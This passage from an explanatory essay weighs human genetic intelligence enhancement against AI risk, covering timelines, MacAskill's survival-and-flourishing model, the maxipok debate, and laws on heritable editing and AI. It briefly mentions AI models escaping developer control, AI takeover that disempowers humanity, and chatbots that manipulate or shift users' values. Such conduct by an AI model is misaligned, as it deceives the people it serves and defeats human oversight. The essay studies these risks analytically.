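| Speed | Decades, including about 20 years for children to grow up | Developers can release a new model within hours or days of finishing it |
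| Distance from present humans | Small for modest gains, uncertain for extreme ones | Large, though AI learns from human writing |
| Reversibility | Nobody can undo a person, but later generations could choose differently | Developers can restore an old version if they still control every copy |
| Concentration of power | Low if families choose, high if a state or company raises the children | High, because a few companies own the leading models |
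| Ease of observation | Private thoughts, but familiar and slowly changing behaviour | Partly readable thoughts, but fast and unfamiliar development |

Speed makes several of the other differences more important. Slow change gives people time to notice a mistake, so poor access to an enhanced person's thoughts is less dangerous than poor access to those of a machine that its owner could copy a million times overnight. Kh has the better case for gains that keep people within the existing human range, but neither side has relevant evidence about an IQ of 300, and Millidge's warning deserves more weight there.

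### Would cleverer people make AI safer?

Benson-Tilsen wants to enhance human intelligence mainly because enhanced people could help deal with the danger from AI. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, he starts by applying the Reversal Test to that danger and concludes that higher human intelligence would probably reduce it.

He also gives more direct reasons. If millions of geniuses were already curing diseases, people would have less reason to gamble on AI. People may get only one attempt at building superhuman AI, so careful thinking in advance matters more than trial and error. Companies would also find it harder to dismiss warnings about AI from people who were plainly cleverer and better informed than their own researchers.

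In the second part, he lists reasons why the plan might backfire, though he does not believe all of them:

- **Clever people might build dangerous AI sooner.** The work offers money and status, and it suits people who like technical puzzles.
- **Safety work might benefit less.** Researchers can improve AI through many separate projects and combine the results, whereas alignment may need a long series of difficult insights.
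- **Regulation might fall behind.** Persuading the public and negotiating laws takes time and legwork, which higher IQs would not speed up much.
- **People might become more capable without becoming wiser.** Benson-Tilsen compares this to giving a three-year-old an adult's strength but not an adult's self-control.

A little arithmetic shows why a general increase in intelligence might not be enough. Suppose that safe AI needs *A* more years of research at the present pace and dangerous AI needs *D*, and that cleverer researchers speed up the two kinds of work by factors of *a* and *d*. Safe AI comes first only if

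A/a < D/d

If safety work needs 60 years (*A*) and dangerous AI is 40 years away (*D*), dangerous AI comes first. Doubling the speed of both safety work and AI development reduces the times to 30 and 20 years, and dangerous AI still comes first. To avoid this, enhanced people would have to speed up safety work more than 1.5 times as much as they sped up AI development, or else help to stop the AI race.

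It is unclear whether enhanced humans would choose to work on safety. A commenter on the second post points out that millions of people have IQs above 145 and almost none of them are trying to reduce the danger from AI. This suggests that intelligence by itself does little to make people notice which problems matter most, although many of these people have other responsibilities and no obvious way to help, so they haven't necessarily judged the problem badly. Benson-Tilsen replied that he was still thinking this through, but expected to conclude that amplification is very valuable and that influencing other traits matters too, for example through good parenting.

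### Would they grow up in time?

Millidge expects the technology for large-scale enhancement to take 15 to 30 years. The first enhanced children would then need at least 20 years to grow up, and more time to solve any problems. He puts the total at 40 to 50 years or more, so enhanced people would make little difference before about 2065.

Most of the people in this dispute expect AI to arrive well before then. Millidge calls ten years a "long" timeline. In *The Problem*, staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's second post expects human-level AI in 5 to 20 years and far more capable AI one to ten years after that. Benson-Tilsen himself sees a substantial chance that it arrives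 within ten years and also that it takes many decades. These people all take the danger from AI very seriously, and sceptics would tend to give later dates.

If AI arrived in ten years, people enhanced on Millidge's schedule would be 30 to 40 years too late. A more optimistic estimate in the same discussion is that $200 million to $1 billion could make strong genetic amplification technically possible within 5 to 10 years. Adding 20 years for the children to grow up, the first enhanced adults would still be 25 to 30 years away. Even that seems hopeful, since Visscher and colleagues think the ability to edit tens or hundreds of causal variants might take 30 years to develop.

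Benson-Tilsen answers that even a small chance of success could be worth a lot. In *New cause area*, he argues that nobody should be more than 80% confident that AI will arrive within 15 years. He thinks that even if it probably will, having enhanced people ready in 40 years instead of 50 could reduce existential risk by about a percentage point.

His figure is plausible on some assumptions. If dangerous AI has the same chance *h* of arriving in each year, the chance that it arrives between years 40 and 50 is

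(1 − h)^40 − (1 − h)^50

This is about 5% if *h* is 5%, about 1% if *h* is 10%, and roughly 0.01% if *h* is 20%. The formula also assumes that AI would be fatal without enhanced people and harmless with them. If each assumption had an even chance of being true, independently of the other, the 5% would fall to about 1.3%. The case for amplification therefore depends heavily on the chance that AI takes several decades, either because progress stalls or because people slow it down.

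### Slowing both

Benson-Tilsen thinks delaying AI should come first, but he argues that people would still eventually need a way out of the danger. A pause would achieve little if AI were just as hard to control afterwards. Someone who accepts this could still want to slow both AI and human enhancement, because the time would be useful even without enhanced people. Researchers could learn to inspect AI more reliably and find out more about how genes affect character, and governments could decide what to allow.

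Ordinary public health measures could also raise intelligence in the meantime, with little risk to anyone's values. Another commenter on Benson-Tilsen's EA Forum post claims that one charity raises IQ for less than $1 a point by reducing children's exposure to lead. Benson-Tilsen welcomes this work, but notes that removing lead works only once and would not produce the exceptional minds he wants.

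The two routes would differ in how easily governments could slow them. Large AI training runs need data centres that governments can find, but small groups with ordinary computers can develop the ideas behind later systems. A slowdown might therefore weaken over the years as those ideas accumulated. Fertility clinics offering enhancement would be fairly visible once many parents used them, but developers could move to a permissive country. One commenter names Singapore and Costa Rica as places that might welcome the investment.

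Slowing the biological route would also mean deciding how to handle research that could serve several purposes. Work on editing many genes might one day prevent disease, but The Hastings Center argues in an essay that it also makes engineering complex traits easier to imagine. The Center criticises scientists for putting off the ethical questions.

Delaying either technology would mean that people die of diseases that better AI or genetic medicine might have cured. Slowing AI is more urgent than slowing genetic enhancement, because AI changes much faster and could affect everyone at once. Genetic enhancement would already be slow if researchers were careful enough to let one lightly modified generation grow up before altering the next more heavily. The commenter who expects human-level AI in 5 to 20 years roughly guesses that, with this caution, even a gain of 20 or 30 IQ points is about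 50 years away.

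## How much should value risks count, and what do laws do about them?

If slowing genetic medicine or AI leads to more deaths, people need some way to weigh those deaths against a loss of meaning or a turn to worse values. Lawmakers face the same choice when they ban a technique that might prevent disease, fearing what else parents would do with it.

The philosopher William MacAskill has helped to develop a simple model for comparing such losses over the long term. MacAskill and Trammell (2025), in *The basic case for better futures*, estimate the value of the future by multiplying two numbers:

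expected value = S × F

S, for surviving, is the chance that humanity gets through this century without an existential catastrophe. F, for flourishing, is how good the future will be on average if humanity survives, where 0 is a worthless future and 1 is about the best future people could achieve.

Suppose S is 0.9 and F is 0.5, so the expected value is 0.45. One more percentage point of survival raises it to 0.91 × 0.5, or 0.455, a gain of 0.005. One more point of value raises it to 0.9 × 0.51, or 0.459, a gain of 0.009. In general, a point of survival adds 0.01 × F and a point of value adds 0.01 × S, so a point of value is worth more whenever S is larger than F.

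| S | F | Gain from one more point of S | Gain from one more point of F | Gain from raising S to 1 | Gain from raising F to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.0065 | 0.175 | 0.325 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.02 | 0.72 |

The last row is close to what MacAskill believes. In *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), he points out that with those numbers, raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing every risk of catastrophe this century.

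The model compares worthless futures with disappointing ones, so S and F do not correspond exactly to capability risks and value risks. A gradual loss of consciousness that nobody resisted is a value risk, but it would lower S because it would leave a worthless future. A mild but permanent dictatorship would lower F, although it is a capability risk.

A point of survival may also be worth less than it seems. In *Supplement*, a reposting of the same paper, MacAskill (2026) imagines that the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. The well-run world has a 2% risk of catastrophe and an F of 19%, and the badly run one has a 38% risk and an F of 1%. Anyone who prevents a catastrophe has probably done so in the badly run world, because 95% of the risk is there. The future they save is therefore worth 1.9% of the best one on average, instead of the 10% given by a simple average of the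 two worlds.

None of this shows how hard it is to gain a point of either kind. MacAskill guesses that the problem of disappointing futures is about 100 times larger than the problem of catastrophe and 10 to 100 times more neglected, but also 10 to 100 times harder to make progress on. If the last two factors cancel out, work on value is about 100 times more worthwhile by his figures. Because every factor is a guess, he is wise to claim only that work on value deserves at least comparable priority.

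He admits that his case is weakest on whether anyone can make progress. He is hopeful mainly because work on AI takeover looked just as hopeless a decade ago, when there was almost nowhere to do it. Davidmanheim (2025), a forum writer, is more doubtful in *but is increasing the value of futures tractable?*, because long-term trajectories are so complex and there is so little evidence about what would improve them.

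### Is the future either very good or worthless?

Bostrom once suggested a rule of thumb called "maxipok": people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi argue that this makes sense only if nearly all possible futures are either very good or close to worthless. They call this assumption Dichotomy and consider three arguments for it:

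- **Any decent civilisation will improve until it is nearly ideal.** They reply that an immortal dictator might learn what was good and not care, or take care never to find out.
- **Goodness has an upper limit that is easy to get close to.** Badness probably has no such limit, they answer, so futures could still differ greatly in how bad they were.
- **The best use of resources is thousands of times better than almost any other.** They are undecided about this. In one survey, over half of respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as the next. On the other hand, few people seem willing to accept a 50% chance of death in exchange for a very long life of perfect happiness.

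Even if the third argument is right, different groups might control different parts of space. If half went to people who pursued the best things and half to people who built endless temples to their god, the result would be about half as good as possible. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum summary of the paper, replies that if a vast number of groups divided space, their differences would average out, and nobody could do much to change the average.

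MacAskill and Assadi also describe a case in which following maxipok leads to the wrong choice. Small terrorist groups have weapons that could kill everyone, and there is a 1% chance that they will. A strong world government would remove the danger but would permanently make civilisation 5% less valuable, through authoritarian control and a loss of cultural and moral diversity. Under maxipok, we should create the government. But in the simple model, the future is worth 0.99 × F without it and 0.95 × F with it, so creating it would be a mistake. If the terrorists had a 10% chance of success, the future would be worth 0.90 × F without the government and still 0.95 × F with it, so creating it would be worthwhile.

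Another commenter on *Against Maxipok* points out that one example does not refute a rule of thumb, since rules of thumb sometimes fail and people still need a better rule to replace one that does. The same commenter suspects that most harmful lock-ins would remove more than 90% of the future's value, which would make them existential catastrophes. If so, maxipok would cover the most important value risks, though not a lasting loss of 5% or 20%. No one has good evidence about how common losses of that size would be.

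### Do smaller changes last?

Another defence of maxipok is that most changes fade. Empires fall and moral fashions pass, so over millions of years perhaps only extinction or a complete lock-in makes any difference. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from MacAskill's research group Forethought, gives two reasons why this argument singles out extinction less clearly than it seems to.

Human extinction may not leave the universe empty. The essay puts the chance that another species on Earth would eventually build a civilisation at more than 50%, and the chance that aliens would otherwise settle this part of space at about 50%. On those figures, preventing extinction might do only a quarter as much good as it appears to. AI systems that killed or disempowered humanity would also probably build a lasting civilisation of their own. Anyone who thinks it is hopeless to predict which civilisations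 will be better therefore has no long-term reason to prevent an AI takeover, though they would still want to prevent the deaths.

Forethought also expects technology to make change less inevitable. A government that could secure itself for 10 years might use that time to secure another 20, and then another 40. People may also become able to choose what their children want. The essay suggests that moral progress may depend on new generations growing up without being pushed too strongly towards their elders' views, a point that applies to gene editing as well as AI. Parents who could make their children share the morality of the day might end that progress, even without a dictator.

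*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a critical review, calls the arguments for lasting effects surprisingly robust but finds no evidence that anyone can predict which effects will be good. For example, immortal rulers might become wiser than mortal ones. The review adds that even slight changes to each generation could transform humanity if each change led to more in the same direction. A modest genetic change would then matter in the long term even if it would not on its own, though embryo selection is currently too weak and too rare to start such a process.

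The model gives almost no weight to temporary losses. If one generation had weaker attachments to their families but their grandchildren's attachments returned to normal, F would hardly change, even though millions of people would have lived worse lives. Someone deciding whether to allow an edit should count those lives too, just as they would count the victims of a war that left no trace after a thousand years.

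### Can one number describe a future?

People disagree about what F should measure. In the gentler *Brave New World*, citizens are healthy and content but indifferent to truth and lasting love. Someone who cares only about pleasure might put F at 0.9 for this world, while someone who thinks that knowledge and love matter in themselves might put it at 0.2. Averaging the two to get 0.55 assumes that both people use the same scale. MacAskill and Assadi note that philosophers have several methods for putting different moral theories on one scale but have not agreed on any. Under some methods, a theory on which the stakes are enormous can largely determine the result even if it is very unlikely to be true.

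Some losses may not be comparable. Suppose one future has longer lives, another has closer families, and a thoughtful person can't say which is better. If the two were exactly equal, adding a year to every life in the first would make it better than the second. But she may still be unable to choose after that change. In that case neither future is better and they are not equal, so no pair of numbers can represent her view. She could still be sure that either is better than a world of lonely people who die young, so large differences can be comparable even when small ones are not.

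The probabilities are just as uncertain. Astronomers can estimate the danger from asteroids by tracking them, but nobody has a record of societies that lost their sense of purpose because of genetic engineering. Suppose the chance of such a loss is between 1% and 20%, and that it would permanently remove between 1% and 20% of the future's value. The expected loss is then between 0.01% and 4%, a 400-fold range. With S at 0.9 and F at 0.5, this is as bad as lowering the chance of survival by between about 0.01 and 3.6 percentage points.

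F can also be negative, in which case a higher chance of survival makes the expected result worse. MacAskill includes the risk of enormous suffering in F, but his essays focus on improving good futures. Fin Moorhouse, who co-wrote some of them, acknowledges this in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*. He also grants that the tone may be missing something when the value of the future is expressed as a fraction.

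These problems make the model a poor tool for deciding whether to permit a particular edit, but it is better at exposing a mistake in reasoning. Someone who ignores every risk that kills nobody is assuming that F is fixed, and the model shows how much could depend on that assumption.

### Who decides what a good future is?

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp think researchers should not build an ideal of the future into the definition of catastrophe. In *Democratising Risk*, they object that the usual definitions rest on a combination of views that few people hold. They cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified as consequentialists (people who judge actions by their results), only some of whom are utilitarians. They also cite a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% of whom were men. They doubt that many people would agree with Bostrom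 that permanent stagnation is an existential catastrophe.

Cremer and Kemp accept that an unpopular view can be true, but they argue that it is undemocratic and dangerous for a small group with wealthy backers and growing influence over governments to set priorities for everyone based on one ideal. They want researchers to study the causes of extinction and global catastrophe separately from the question of which kinds of society are good.

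The separation Cremer and Kemp propose would make the study of catastrophe less partisan, but it would leave value risks to someone else. A government that planned only for deaths and collapse would still be making a value judgement that other losses could wait. Their proposal for wider public deliberation is more useful here, because people cannot decide what to do about value risks without discussing what they value.

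The objection also applies to laws that ban genetic editing for the sake of human dignity. Dignity is at least as contested as utility. Bostrom thinks posthumans could have it, while Kass thinks that trying to become more than human could be degrading. Utility and dignity also lead people to opposite fears. According to *Democratising Risk*, Bostrom has written that permanently ruling out a transformation of human biology may be an existential catastrophe, but a defender of dignity might say the same about permitting one.

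Parliaments debate and ratify such bans, so the bans have a better claim to represent people than a research paper has, but they may still not match public opinion. In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey, 72% of Americans said that changing a baby's genes to treat a serious disease present at birth would be appropriate, but only 19% said the same about making a baby more intelligent. If people in other countries agree, a ban on enhancement has broad support, but extending it to the treatment of serious disease does not, unless voters are persuaded that the technique is unsafe or would lead to enhancement.

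### What do bans on heritable editing protect?

Lawmakers and scientific societies have given three main kinds of reason for restricting heritable editing. Safety reasons concern physical harm to the child and later generations. Consent reasons arise because the child cannot agree to the edit. Value reasons concern dignity, equality and the kind of society that editing might produce. If editing became perfectly accurate, only the safety reasons would disappear.

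UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, relied mostly on arguments about value. Its Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights (1997) connects the human genome with the unity and dignity of all people and calls it, "in a symbolic sense", the heritage of humanity. It also requires consent and an assessment of risks and benefits before research or treatment that affects a person's genome. The declaration is not binding and does not clearly ban heritable editing. Its one example of a practice contrary to dignity is reproductive cloning, and it asks UNESCO's bioethics committee to consider whether heritable changes could be another. In 2015 the committee called for a moratorium and warned that such editing could endanger people's equal dignity and revive eugenics. This argument is close to Fukuyama's and has the same weakness, since people can have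 equal rights without having similar genes.

Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention is a firmer rule. The convention came into force in 1999 and binds the roughly 30 European countries that have ratified it. Under Article 13, doctors may alter a person's genome only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and only if they do not aim to change the genome of any descendants. A heritable edit would be unlawful even if it were perfectly safe and spared a child a fatal disease. The article itself contains no reasons, but the official explanatory report mentions a danger to the species and, above all, the fear that someone would produce individuals or whole groups with specified qualities. A Council of Europe committee re-examined the article and published clarifications in 2022, but left the ban in place. Britain and Germany never signed the convention, but both ban heritable editing under their own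 laws.

The United States has no general law making heritable editing a crime. But since December 2015, Congress has added a rider to the bill that funds the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), forbidding the agency to spend money considering trials that involve intentionally edited embryos. No such trial can lawfully start without the FDA, so the rider has the effect of a ban. NPR reported that it still applied in late September 2026. Congress gave no reason in the rider, but in 2015 the House committee responsible for it mentioned unknown side effects and unresolved safety and ethical issues.

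Congress has to renew the rider each year, so it could end the ban by leaving the rider out of a single bill. While the ban lasts, the FDA cannot assess evidence that a trial would be safe. Alta Charo, a professor emerita of law and bioethics, told NPR that she fears "genome-editing tourism" to countries with looser rules.

The most recent major appeal came from people who make and study gene therapies. *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, 2025) announced that the Alliance, the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT) and the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy wanted a worldwide pause. ISCT (2025) gave three reasons: too little evidence of safety, few patients who would need the technique as other treatments improve, and no worldwide agreement on the ethics.

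BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* reports that the call has no legal force, though its backers meant it to guide national legislatures. The three organisations repeated the call in November 2025, after news of commercial plans, in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing*. In August 2026, Smith and Hunt backed it again and added that public discussion had not adequately addressed the dangers of eugenics and greater inequality.

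| Rule or appeal | Legal force | Safety | Consent | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO declaration (1997) | None | Assess risks and benefits first | Required for research and treatment | Main reason: dignity and equality |
| Oviedo Convention, Article 13 | Binds countries that ratified it | Danger to the species | Not mentioned in the article | Main reason: fear of people made to order |
| US funding rider (since 2015) | Binding, renewed yearly | Unknown side effects | Not a stated reason | Unresolved ethical issues |
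| Ten-year moratorium (2025) | None | Main reason | Not one of the three reasons | No agreement on ethics |

Consent plays a surprisingly small part, given how often it comes up in debate. This is probably for the best, because parents already consent to medical treatment for babies, and a rule requiring the future child's agreement would forbid too much.

National laws also differ in their reasons. The French Civil Code forbids harming the integrity of the human species. Canada's 2004 law, which punishes heritable editing with up to ten years in prison, lists the integrity of the human genome among its principles. China made implanting edited embryos a crime in 2021, after the He Jiankui case, and classed it as an offence against public health. Françoise Baylis and colleagues (*The CRISPR Journal*, 2020) found policies on genetic modification of embryos or reproductive cells in 96 countries.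 Of these countries, 75 prohibited using an edited embryo to start a pregnancy, including five with possible exceptions. None of the 96 expressly allowed it.

The US rider and the proposed moratorium do not cover embryo selection, which American parents can already use to try for a more intelligent child. This would be a large gap if lawmakers' main worry were that parents would choose their children's qualities. European rules go further. The Oviedo Convention bans using fertility treatment to choose a child's sex, except to avoid a serious sex-linked disease, and British clinics may not select embryos by their genetic scores for intelligence.

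### Why do AI rules look so different?

Most rules for advanced AI are based on what a system might be able to do. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a rough measure of its abilities. Its developer must then assess and reduce serious dangers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing something like helping to make a weapon or escaping its developer's control. A companion program that left a million people less interested in their friends would not meet this definition.

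A few AI rules come closer to protecting values or dignity:

- **Manipulation.** Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm. The Act links this ban to human dignity and freedom.
- **Social scoring.** The Act also bans scoring people by their behaviour or character if this leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment.
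- **Companion chatbots.** A Californian law in force since January 2026 requires operators to remind users they know to be children, at least every three hours, to take a break and that they are talking to a machine.
- **Dignity in general.** The Council of Europe opened a treaty on AI for signature in 2024 that requires members to respect human dignity and individual autonomy but leaves them to choose how.
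- **Official values.** China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to uphold "core socialist values".

In an experiment by Rahman and colleagues, chatbots briefly shifted people's priorities towards achievement and independence. The EU's ban on manipulation would probably not cover these chatbots, because they used no deceptive technique and the experiment gave no sign of significant harm. To prove a breach, a regulator has to identify a harmful decision, but value drift may consist of thousands of decisions that are each harmless.

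Of the rules listed, China's addresses an AI system's values most directly and is also the most troubling. It gives the government a say in the values that millions of people encounter every day, and citizens cannot vote that government out. A democratic government could also misuse such a power, so protecting people's ability to question their values would be safer than requiring AI to teach approved ones.

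Genetic and AI law differ partly for practical reasons. A legislature can define an edited embryo and ban its use without judging each parent's motives, but it can't ban every conversation that might change what someone cares about. Politics is another reason. A commenter on *Against Maxipok* observes that the United States, China and Russia might all promise not to end the world, even though they have little hope of agreeing on which values should last.

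Lawmakers can avoid fixing an ideal too early without agreeing on one. MacAskill and Assadi recommend that major treaties lapse unless countries renew them, and that governments postpone irreversible decisions. MacAskill calls the aim "viatopia", a state in which people are safe, hold many moral views and can still steer towards a better future. By this standard, the ten-year moratorium and the yearly US rider have an advantage over Article 13, because their supporters have to make the case for renewing them.

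A moratorium's expiry date is useful only if people learn something before it arrives. In ten years, laboratories could find out whether gene editors make fewer mistakes, but not how edited children feel about their lives, because there would be no such children under a moratorium. Spiked Media's *Global Observatory for Genome Editing 2025* (2025) describes a separate proposal, issued four days before the gene-therapy societies' call, for an international process to write a charter on emerging technologies and human dignity. That process could at least begin the ethical discussion the societies want, though a charter that only endorsed dignity in general terms would leave countries just as divided over which edits to allow.
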